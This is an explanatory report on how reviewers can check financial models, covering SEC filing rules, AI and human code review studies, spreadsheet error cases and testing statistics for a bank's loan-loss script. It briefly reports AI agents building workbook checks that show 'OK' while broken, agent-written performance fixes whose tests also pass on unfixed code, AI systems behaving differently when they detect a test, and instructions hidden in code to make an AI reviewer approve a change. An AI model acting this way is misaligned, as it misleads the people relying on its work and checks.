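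The SEC wanted most issuers to file the waterfall as Python source code. Investors would load data on the individual loans, enter their own assumptions about defaults, early repayments and interest rates, and see what each class would receive until the deal ended.

#### The case for the program

The SEC thought the financial crisis had shown that investors lacked the tools to understand these securities. It argued that a deal's sponsor had a coded version of the waterfall when the sale began, while each investing institution had to code the written rules itself. Investors had also complained that they had too little time to analyse deals. With one filed program, they could start testing a deal at once and make full use of the loan data that the SEC also planned to require. Bloomberg, which sells modelling software, supported the idea.

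The plan was hard to reconcile with the SEC's own filing rules, which bar executable code from EDGAR. The rules define executable code as instructions that go beyond a browser's or reader's built-in ability to display web pages, PDFs and still images. The SEC reasoned that Python source needs no conversion before it runs, so issuers would not have to publish executable code. But the definition covers scripts as well as binary files, and a member of the public pointed out that a Python program plainly meets it. Python source does no harm while it is stored on EDGAR as text, but an investor who downloads and runs the program takes on the risk.

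#### Cost and liability

The American Securitization Forum's *Supplemental Comment Letter* (2010) reported that the Forum's members could not agree on the plan. Issuers strongly opposed it. They accepted that a program containing only the payment rules would match the contract, but they regarded a program that calculated future payments from an investor's assumptions as a forecasting tool. Because the program would be part of the prospectus, the legal document offering the securities for sale, they expected to be strictly liable for its errors.

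Issuers also said they knew of no issuer that wrote its own programs of this kind, and that specialist vendors had spent tens of millions of dollars on theirs. Even those programs left out unlikely conditions to stay usable. One issuer compared a program as exact as the SEC wanted to a map "as big as the city it seeks to depict". Deals backed by credit cards posed another problem, because the accounts in the pool and the securities they support keep changing.

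Ryan Bubb, a law professor, argued that the SEC had found no real gap in information, because issuers already had to disclose the loan data and contract terms, and investors could license software to model them. *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc* (Cheng, 2015) records that Intex, the leading vendor of that software, paid for Bubb's report and gave it to the SEC. Intex had an interest in the outcome, since a free program in every filing would have competed with its product. Bubb's account also weakens the issuers' point about cost. For mortgage deals, the underwriter or issuer typically coded the waterfall with Intex's software or paid Intex to do it, so a coded version often existed, but investors needed a licence to use it.

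The SEC dropped the program from its revised proposal of August 2011 but said it planned to propose it again. The final rules of August 2014 required machine-readable loan data for several types of security but not the program, so the official payment rules stayed in prose. SEC staff met Intex to discuss the idea as late as April 2015.

### Insurance rating models

American insurers file their pricing models with state insurance departments, mostly through SERFF, an online system run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Regulators usually receive documents and tables describing a model. The association gives them a list of items to request, such as the data sources, the variables, the weight of each variable and tests of how well the model fits.

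In the most familiar kind of pricing model, the insurer multiplies a base price by a factor for each of the customer's characteristics. A short table of these factors and the base price is often enough to recalculate a premium. If the base is $800, the factor for the driver's age is 1.10 and the factor for the district is 0.95, the premium is $836, and a regulator can check it with a calculator. A model that combines hundreds of decision trees has no such table, so the regulator would need the model itself or every tree written out.

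### What each form lets a reviewer check

| Form | What a reviewer can check | What a reviewer may be unable to check |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | The stated method, assumptions and results | Results for any input the author did not print |
| Source text | The program's written rules and, after setup, its results | Packages and services that the text only names |
| Live file, such as a workbook or browser application | How results respond to new inputs | Whether a converted file matches the original program |
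| Container | The program together with its own libraries | Services outside the container, or anything at all if the reviewer's computer can't run it |
| Hosted access | Results for many inputs, with little setup | The code, unless the host reveals it, and changes that the host makes later |

None of these forms would give the bank's committee the hosted language model, so even a script packed in a container would depend on the provider for its grades. The agent can partly make up for this by saving the model's reply for every borrower and filing the replies as data. Reviewers could then compare each grade with the notes and rerun everything after the grading step without contacting the provider.

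The committee could keep the memo as a PDF and also ask for the script as text, the workbook with live formulas, the saved replies and a list of package versions. These files may describe the same method differently, so someone has to compare them. If the memo gives grade 3 a 2% chance of default and the script uses 3%, the expected loss on the $2 million loan is $16,000 by the memo's method and $24,000 by the script's. The script's figure would go into the accounts, even if the directors had read only the memo.

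## Reading code when AI writes most of it

Somebody at the bank now has to read the 600-line script. Programmers have checked each other's code for decades, and since 2025 many have had to check code that AI writes faster than people can read. Their experience is the best available guide to what the bank's reader can achieve.

### How code review works

A review usually starts with a *pull request*, a proposed change to a body of code. The author submits the changed lines with a title and a description. Reviewers see a *diff*, which marks every line the change adds or removes, and comment on particular lines. The author replies or revises the code. Once a reviewer approves the change, somebody merges it into the main code.

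The code in the earlier example skips borrowers whose notes are missing. The diff might show two new lines, which anyone could read in seconds. But a reviewer can't judge them without knowing how the bank wants to treat such borrowers, which isn't in the diff.

Finding defects is only one purpose of code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership. If the analyst who maintains the bank's forecast leaves, a second person will already have read the script. Reviewers may also find other things more reliably than defects. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft in which most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. A review also covers only the source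 code, which may differ from the program that people later install.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests had the company's label for AI-authored work.

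Early AI users were already far more productive than other developers, so comparing the two groups would have been misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI. Developers started in different months, so coworkers whose AI use did not change in a given month showed what would probably have happened anyway. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, about four of the six extra pull requests would be attributed to AI.

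By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times its old level as use accumulated. Output per developer across the company rose 2.09-fold, and the data can't show how much of the remaining increase was due to AI. The method doesn't cover the findings on review, because review changed for everyone at about the same time. Those figures only compare one company before and after.

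The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues call a review *substantive* if a person writes at least one comment, and a *silent approval* if a person approves without writing anything. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half.

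Because the total grew so much, counts give a clearer picture than percentages. For every 100 pull requests that the company handled before the rise, it later handled 310:

| What people did with the pull request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes people commented on grew roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, to 99. At least about half of those had an AI review, since only about 50 of the 310 changes lacked one.

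A reviewer who approves a change silently may have read it closely and found nothing to add, and a written comment can be trivial. Still, the median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month while giving roughly twice as many silent approvals. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers, who did not get faster.

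#### What the flat revert rate can show

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one broke something. Reverts did not rise as a share of the company's pull requests. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging AI-authored work, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Both results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

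These figures are weaker evidence that the company could safely reduce human review. If the revert rate stays constant while the number of pull requests grows, more faulty changes still get through. At a rate of 2%, 100 pull requests would lead to two reverts and 310 to about six. The changes the company labels as AI may also tend to be safer ones, and revert counts don't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

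Above all, somebody has to notice a fault before they can undo it. If the bank's script set the expected loss to zero for borrowers with missing notes, it would still run every month without an error message. Nobody would revert the change until those borrowers began to default, and perhaps not even then.

#### Evidence from other projects

Studies elsewhere disagree about whether human scrutiny is weakening. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so Yu and colleagues suspect that habit is the cause.

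*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in open-source projects. More than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written ones.

Some of the disagreement comes from whom researchers count as an independent reviewer. In 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work looks well supervised if that developer counts as independent and poorly supervised otherwise. Excluding the developer is the stricter view, and it matches the independence that banks already expect of their model validators.

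### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, then collected 2,590 survey responses there in July and August 2026. Of the 322 people who answered a question about the focus of their reviews, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as intent and design, and 14% disagreed. AI makes this shift easier by fixing small errors before a person looks at the code. Reviewers also have less choice because they no longer have time to read every line.

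The burden of reviewing has grown too. Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Oversized changes had become more common according to 60% and less common according to 13%, while 49% met authors who could not explain their own changes more often and 26% less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. Some problems had become less common, such as descriptions of changes that lacked necessary context.

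AI review did not solve the problem of volume. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used AI for review or saw its comments, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty, possibly because heavy workloads had driven them to try it. Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Both findings can be true if each review takes less time but the number of reviews keeps growing. The survey can't show whether this explains the results, because it relies on people's own judgement and only 9% of those invited took part.

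### How many defects AI and human reviewers catch

Researchers can test an AI reviewer on old pull requests that contained a bug somebody later confirmed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1,000 such cases from 98 open-source projects. A human reviewer had spotted the bug before the merge in half of the cases, and people discovered it only afterwards in the rest.

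The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, counting only its five most important comments, and cost about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, identified 47.7%. Models released since that July test probably do better.

Yang and colleagues chose 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed, so the human score was 50% by design. The AI found 64.2% of the bugs the humans had missed, and missed 20.4% of those they had caught. People and AI together would have caught 821 of the 1,000 bugs, and the AI alone 719, so a company that dropped its human reviewers would have missed 102 more.

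The bank should expect AI reviewers to score lower on its own script. Yang and colleagues ran a second test on 800 cases from one large company's private code, and the AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. In that code, reviewers could recognise far fewer of the bugs from the changed lines alone, without knowing the project. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of work.

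Most failures were errors of judgement. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of six leading models, the models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code. In one case, a code comment and the pull request description both described what the code was supposed to do, and every model accepted a condition that did something else. An AI or human reviewer who reads the bank's memo before the script could make the same mistake.

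Other tests produced much lower scores. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used older and smaller models, and the best of them found about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A committee that judged an AI reviewer by how sensible its comments sounded could therefore badly overrate it.

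#### Errors that only an insider would recognise

Some code is wrong only because it breaks a convention in its field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) includes a test of five short programs, each with one such bug. One program divided insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days where the convention was to use the actual number of days. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and on how visible the error was in the arithmetic. Five programs is a tiny sample, but the result is relevant to the loan-loss script, where skipping borrowers is an error only because the bank needs an estimate for every loan.

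People have a similar advantage in reviewing instructions written in plain language. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers raised 1,912 concerns, many of them about something missing, untrue or out of date. Under strict scoring, three AI reviewers each raised fewer than 4% of those concerns. The prompt that tells the bank's hosted model how to grade a borrower is the same kind of text, so a credit officer should read it even if nobody reads the code around it.

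An AI reviewer's verdict can also contradict its comments. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), one small Claude model accepted 28 faulty changes but described the defect in 16 of those reviews. Anyone who read only the verdicts would have missed those warnings.

### The dispute over ending human review

Monperrus wants companies to stop requiring human review of most code changes. He mainly objects to the common arrangement in which AI writes the code and a person must approve it. He argues that people struggle to find subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows as agents write code faster. Developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their working time on review, and human review adds less as AI catches more defects. He would have an independent agent review each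 change and call in a person when its confidence is low or the risk is high.

According to Newman and colleagues, OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". By contrast, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, have guidelines that require human review of every pull request. They cite security and the need for a person to be responsible.

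Monperrus takes several objections to AI code review seriously. An AI reviewer may miss a defect, and his main remedy is to require several independent agents to agree before a change is approved. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, so for security he would rely on advanced models that specialise in it. An attacker can hide an instruction to approve the change in a comment or other text in the code, and he acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. AI may also not understand a system's overall design, but he replies that reviewers of individual changes rarely check it either, and that companies should review designs separately.

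His argument about understanding is less convincing. He expects agents to explain changes on demand, but a team that can ask for an explanation may not know when it needs one. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed hesitated to hand review to an agent because reading changes was the main way to know what was happening in the product.

The data from He and colleagues support Monperrus's account that much human review became approval without comment, but they don't establish that AI can replace the rest. In the test by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers had caught about a tenth of all the bugs that the best AI reviewer then missed. Catching those may not be worth the time on a routine website change, but it could be on a program that sets a figure in a bank's accounts.

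The two sides would give the bank more similar advice than their slogans suggest. Monperrus would still have people review high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must answer. The loan-loss script would probably qualify for that review. The sides would disagree about a change that only widens a column in the workbook, because OWASP and Debian would have a person review that too.

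### Choices for a reviewer

The simplest choice is to ask for smaller changes. The bank could divide its script into three pull requests: one that reads the loan data and notes, one that obtains the grades, and one that looks up the rates and adds up the losses. A reader could check each part in one sitting. Errors can still arise between parts, for example if the first drops a borrower and the last relies on every borrower being present, so one person should also read the whole script.

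Code authors can do more of the review work. Newman and colleagues asked developers to name the two most helpful changes to their team's practices. The top answers were expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it (27%) and explaining the author's intent (26%). These figures reflect developers' opinions, not measured effects.

When an agent has written the code, the person who asked for it has to act as the author. At the bank, the analyst should be able to explain every part of the script and should write down the conventions it must follow. One convention might be that a borrower with missing notes keeps last month's grade. A human or AI reviewer who had read that would have a good chance of catching the line that skips such borrowers.

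An AI review can come before the human one, and works best if the code's author runs it and deals with the comments, since sifting them takes time. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the changes AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from people. AI comments can also influence the person who reads them. In a controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The bank's reviewer could avoid some of this influence by reading the riskiest lines before opening the AI's comments.

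Finally, a company can reserve human attention for risks it has named in advance. He and colleagues advise deciding beforehand which changes may skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. Meta does this on a large scale with a system called RADAR, which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. A change must pass several checks to merge without a human review:

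- Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, including code that falls under US law on financial reporting controls.
- A statistical model scores the risk of an incident. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5%, while some trusted automated sources may use the safest 50%.
- An AI reviewer reads the change and must be highly confident that it is safe.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers reverted the merged changes a third as often as other changes, and the merged changes caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of that difference could arise because RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. The figures show that Meta can pick out low-risk changes, but not how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented.

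Under Meta's first rule, a person would probably have to review the loan-loss script, because its result goes into the bank's accounts. The bank could write a narrower rule that requires a person to read any change to the default rates, the prompt, the treatment of missing data or the script's permissions, but lets an AI alone approve a change to the workbook's colours. For each named risk, the reviewer would write a sentence on what they checked, because an approval without comment leaves no evidence that anyone considered the borrowers with missing notes.

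## Reviewing spreadsheets

The loan-loss package also contains a workbook, which is a program even though its printed columns of balances look much like a table in the memo. Its results normally come from formulas, which can draw on hidden sheets, links to other files and macros (small programs stored in the workbook). A printout usually shows only the values in the visible cells. Someone who opens the workbook also sees the results and has to click on a cell to see its formula, whereas a diff shows a code reviewer every changed line.

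### A total that stops one row short

Suppose cells B2 to B6 list five loans, in thousands of dollars: 120, 80, 95, 105 and 60. They add up to 460. The total in cell D2 uses the formula =SUM(B2:B5), which leaves out the last loan.

| What the reviewer looks at | Total shown | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| The PDF, with five loans and no formulas | 400 | 460 |
| The live file, where a click on D2 shows that the range ends at B5 | 400 | 460 |
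| The live file after someone inserts a loan of 50 between the second and third | 450 | 510 |
| The live file after someone types a loan of 50 below the last one | 400 | 510 |

A reader of the PDF could catch the error by adding up five numbers, but nobody will do that for 5,000 loans. Inserting a row can make the error harder to suspect, because the program expands the range to include the new loan. The analyst sees the total rise by 50, as it should, and may conclude that the formula works.

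A correct formula can give a different answer after approval even if nobody edits the file. Suppose the total includes only loans with a payment in the past 90 days, and the formula gets the current date from TODAY(). The borrower who owes 105 last paid on 1 September, and the others have all paid recently. On 20 November, 80 days after that payment, the committee approves a total of 460. Anyone who opens the file on 5 December, 95 days after the payment, sees 355 because the formula no longer counts that loan.

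A link to another file can have the same effect. If the workbook takes its default rates from a file that credit risk staff maintain, and they raise a rate, the expected losses rise the next time the workbook updates its links.

Converting a workbook to a PDF can introduce errors. In September 2008, while buying assets of the failed bank Lehman Brothers, Barclays sent its law firm a spreadsheet of contracts to include in the deal. Hidden rows held contracts marked "n", which were not part of it. According to Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets*, the junior lawyer who reformatted the file for the court's website did not know about those rows. The ABA Journal reported that the resulting list wrongly included 179 contracts, and the firm had to ask the bankruptcy court to exclude them.

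### Regulators that require working formulas

Some utility commissions, which decide how much power and water companies may charge, require spreadsheets with working formulas. The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission wants ordinary documents as searchable PDFs, but if a spreadsheet displays results calculated from formulas, the company must file it in Excel format with every formula included. The commission also bans locked, password-protected or hidden cells and tabs.

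The New Mexico Administrative Code requires "fully functional" files in certain rate cases, so that the commission's staff and other parties can change a figure and trace its effect on the revenue the company needs. If some inputs come from programs that the company can't turn into a spreadsheet, it must rerun those programs when staff reasonably ask for different inputs. The bank's committee could adopt the same rule for the language model's grades, which also come from outside the workbook.

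### How many errors people make and find

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiles 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets on their own. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an error. Even this low rate makes a wrong final figure likely, because each result depends on the cells before it. If every cell has an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, a chain of 25 cells has about a 37% chance of being entirely right (0.961^25), and a chain of 100 cells has about a 2% chance. The odds should be somewhat better for real workbooks, because the people building them correct some mistakes along the way.

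Panko collected the results of intensive inspections of 85 workbooks in actual use, mostly carried out by commercial auditing firms. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the workbooks. Companies may send auditors the workbooks they already worry about, which would raise that figure. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that Powell's 2007 study of 50 working spreadsheets found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. Each mistake affected about ten cells on average, so there were roughly ten separate mistakes per workbook on average.

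People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors. Panko describes one of the nine, in which experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% noticed even the simplest error, fewer than 10% noticed the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. In another experiment, people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors. Omissions are especially easy to miss because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

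Groups do better than individuals. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) estimates that a group checking every cell will catch about 80% of errors. If three people each found a random 60%, together they would find 94%, so colleagues probably tend to miss the same errors. Group inspection is also slow. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that formal inspections of software cover only about 100 statements per session, because people find less in longer sessions. Panko cites a survey of two organisations whose spreadsheets averaged over 4,000 formulas. At 100 formulas per session, a spreadsheet that size would take more than 40 sessions, unless the reviewers could treat copied formulas as one.

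### The JPMorgan workbook that passed a model review

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank capped the office's *value at risk*, an estimate of how much it could lose in a day in ordinary markets. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the office exceeded its $95 million cap on 16 January and pushed the bank over its bank-wide limit. The office's staff were already seeking approval for a new model that would produce a lower estimate.

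The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model on 30 January. For 27 January, the first trading day it covered, the model estimated the office's value at risk at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one. The reviewers knew that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets, and they called the process "error prone". They asked for a plan to automate it, but nobody set a deadline or carried the plan out. The bank would normally have run the two models side by side for several months, but this time the group did not compare their results.

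After the approval, the model's developer entered data into several spreadsheets each trading day, and people often changed the formulas. The bank later found a calculation error that had probably halved the model's measure of volatility (how much prices move) and so lowered the value at risk. Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an unsigned online case study, explains that a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula always gave half the right answer.

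It isn't clear how much of the drop on 27 January came from this error, since the new method was meant to give a lower figure anyway. The loss, which Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) puts at $6 billion, also had causes besides the formula. The traders chose their positions, and the bank left the cap at $95 million after the measured risk had halved. But the new figure let the traders triple the portfolio, from $51 billion to $157 billion by the end of March, without another breach. The old model would have shown the office over its cap throughout, so the side-by-side run that the bank skipped would have exposed the problem within days.

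The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made a spreadsheet error that outsiders could not find without the live file. In 2010 they reported that countries with public debt above 90% of national output had average growth of −0.1%. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce their results. He found out why only after they gave him their working spreadsheet in April 2013, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, calculated average growth of 2.2% for countries above that level of debt. A formula had left out some countries, but New Statesman's *Reinhart and Rogoff* calls this the least important of three faults. Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded available data and weighted the results in an unusual way. A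 reviewer who checked only that the formulas worked would have missed both of these faults.

### Workbooks made by AI

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding test so far, tested more than 20 agents on building 101 financial workbooks from scratch. The longest task would take an experienced person about 33 hours. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's coding program Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and break very few of more than 100 rules for clear, reusable spreadsheets. On answers alone, the most accurate agent got 59% of the medium and harder tasks right, and 45% of the hardest group. The test has no human score for comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

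The strongest agents rarely made the slips that people look for when they audit formulas. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the wrong workbooks resulted from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. Some agents, for example, paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month. The formulas in such a workbook can all be consistent, so the reviewer has to compare them with the instructions.

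Other faults don't make the answers wrong. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) found in *MBABench* that agents working inside Excel tended to type in numbers where formulas belonged. The numbers were usually right, because the agents had calculated them elsewhere. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude pasted in the results as plain values, so they don't update when someone changes an input. In another case, Claude added up the wrong run of quarters but still got the right answer because neighbouring quarters had similar values.

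Agents also write checks that don't work. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks whose main status indicator could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In one, the indicator's formula counted cells containing "FAIL", so it did not count broken checks, which display an error such as #VALUE! instead.

AI auditors have done well on a small sheet and much worse on large workbooks. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all of them, while many others missed odd-looking numbers or a profit formula that left out fixed costs. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) used 100 faulty workbooks, averaging 21 sheets each, and did not tell the models what was wrong or where. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, repaired about half of the affected cells overall and about 40% of those affected by typed-in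 numbers. It fully corrected only 12 workbooks, though the standard was harsh because one wrong cell anywhere counted as failure. Newer models probably do better.

Asking a model narrow questions seems to help. Poeltl and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge workbooks against 109 rules, such as whether row labels were clear. On 12 workbooks that experts also graded, it missed 11% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the rules that the workbooks had met. The model did not have to decide whether the final figures were right because the researchers had an answer key, which the bank's committee won't have.

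### Reviewing the bank's workbook

American bank guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but the committee should still review this workbook because its totals go into the accounts. The committee should first ask for the live, unlocked file and every file it links to. Before testing, the analyst should replace TODAY() with a typed reporting date, and linked default rates with copied ones that show their source and date, so that the committee approves the same version its reviewers tested.

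The reviewer can now map the formulas by revealing hidden rows and sheets, listing any macros and remaining links, and marking each cell as an input, a formula or a typed-in result. Formulas copied down a column should follow one pattern, so thousands of formulas may reduce to a few dozen patterns, and a typed number among them stands out. The map also shows where each range ends, so it would reveal that the total of the five loans stops at B5. Software can do much of this by static analysis, which examines formulas without running them, and *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) combines static analysis with AI.

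Someone else should recalculate the main figures from the loan data and the bank's written method, without looking at the workbook's formulas. If the bank uses an AI for this, it should choose a different model from the one that built the workbook, because the same model could misread the method the same way twice. Even then, a credit officer should check how both versions interpreted the method.

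Next, the reviewer changes the inputs. Adding 10 to the last of the five loans should raise the total by 10, but in the faulty sheet the total stays at 400. Values pasted in place of formulas also fail this test. The reviewer should also add a loan at the bottom of the list, make neighbouring quarters very different, and put an error into one of the checks to see whether the warning light still shows "OK".

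After approval, the bank should lock every cell except the inputs. This doesn't conflict with Washington's ban on locked cells, which is there for the people who test a workbook, not for the copy in monthly use. The bank should also keep a fingerprint of the approved formulas and settings, excluding the loan balances because they change every month.

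## Running, testing and proving

A reviewer who changes one loan in the workbook to see whether the total moves is testing the workbook. The bank can test the whole loan-loss forecast in five main ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: rerunning the script, testing it on chosen inputs, testing it on random inputs or ones designed to make it fail, using it alongside the old forecast, and proving that it meets a stated requirement. The line that skips borrowers with missing notes is a good test of each method.

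### Running the script again

*Re-execution* means running a submitted program again to see whether it gives the reported results, as FDA reviewers do with some drug applications. If the bank's reviewers get the figure in the memo, they know that the filed script and data can produce it, but not whether it is right, because the script skips the same borrowers every time.

The reviewers should use the hosted model's saved replies, which should reproduce the total to the cent. A separate run with new grades is also worth doing because it shows how much the forecast depends on chance variation in the model's answers.

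Running a program again can also expose claims that nobody checked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 already merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

### Tests on chosen inputs

A test gives the program an input for which the tester knows the right answer. Unusual inputs, such as a loan with a zero balance or a reply from the language model that isn't a grade, tend to reveal the most. A test with one borrower whose notes are missing would expose the faulty line. But somebody has to think of that test, and an agent that overlooked such borrowers when it wrote the script may overlook them again when it writes the tests.

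A passing test shows little if faulty code would pass it too. *Merged, Not Measured* found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. A reviewer can check for this by running the new tests on the old version, where at least one should fail. If there is no old version, the reviewer can use *mutation testing*, which means planting an error, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and seeing whether any test fails.

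### Random and hostile inputs

A *fuzzer* generates thousands of inputs, including many that no person would think of. Testers don't have the right answers for these inputs, so they look for crashes or violations of general rules. For example, every loan that enters the script should appear in its results, and the order of the loans should not affect the total. The first rule would expose the faulty line as soon as the fuzzer produced a borrower without notes.

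An adversarial tester, who may be a person or an AI, studies the program and searches for an input that breaks it. This usually finds rare failures faster than random testing. But the bank can't use the results to estimate how often those failures would happen in normal use, because the tester deliberately picks abnormal cases.

### Trial use beside the old system

Running the new forecast alongside the old one tests it on real inputs, a step JPMorgan skipped with its value-at-risk model. Reviewers can then investigate each disagreement between the two. If the new forecast skips borrowers with missing notes and the old one covers them, someone can trace the difference to the faulty line, but the trial won't reveal the problem if both forecasts skip them.

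### What a clean record shows

Suppose a program fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and each test is an independent random draw from those uses. The chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

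| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true failure rate after 300 clean runs may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 1%. A trial over two quarters gives only six monthly runs. That is too few for the shortcut, and by the exact formula the failure rate could still be as high as 39% a month. If a test fails and the analyst fixes the script, the count should start again, because the earlier successes came from a different program.

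The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose the language model never misreads typed notes but misreads 10% of scanned ones, and scanned notes make up 2% of the loan book. A sample of 300 borrowers would contain about six with scanned notes, and there is a 53% chance that the model reads all six correctly. If the bank then buys a lender that keeps its notes on paper, and scanned notes rise to 40% of the book, the model will misread 400 notes in every 10,000, when the bank had inferred from its error-free sample that there would be at most 100 failures.

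The tests must also be independent. If one officer wrote the notes for all 300 borrowers from the same template, the bank has learned little about other officers' notes. The tester must also be able to recognise a failure. Someone who counts the loans can easily spot a missing borrower, but nobody knows for certain whether grade 3 is right on the day the model gives it.

Finally, the test results apply only if nothing changes afterwards. If the provider updates the model or an analyst rewrites the prompt, the 300 runs are evidence only about the old version, so the bank has to keep monitoring results after release. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a long series of tests without failures is weaker evidence about real use.

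### Passing tests and being acceptable

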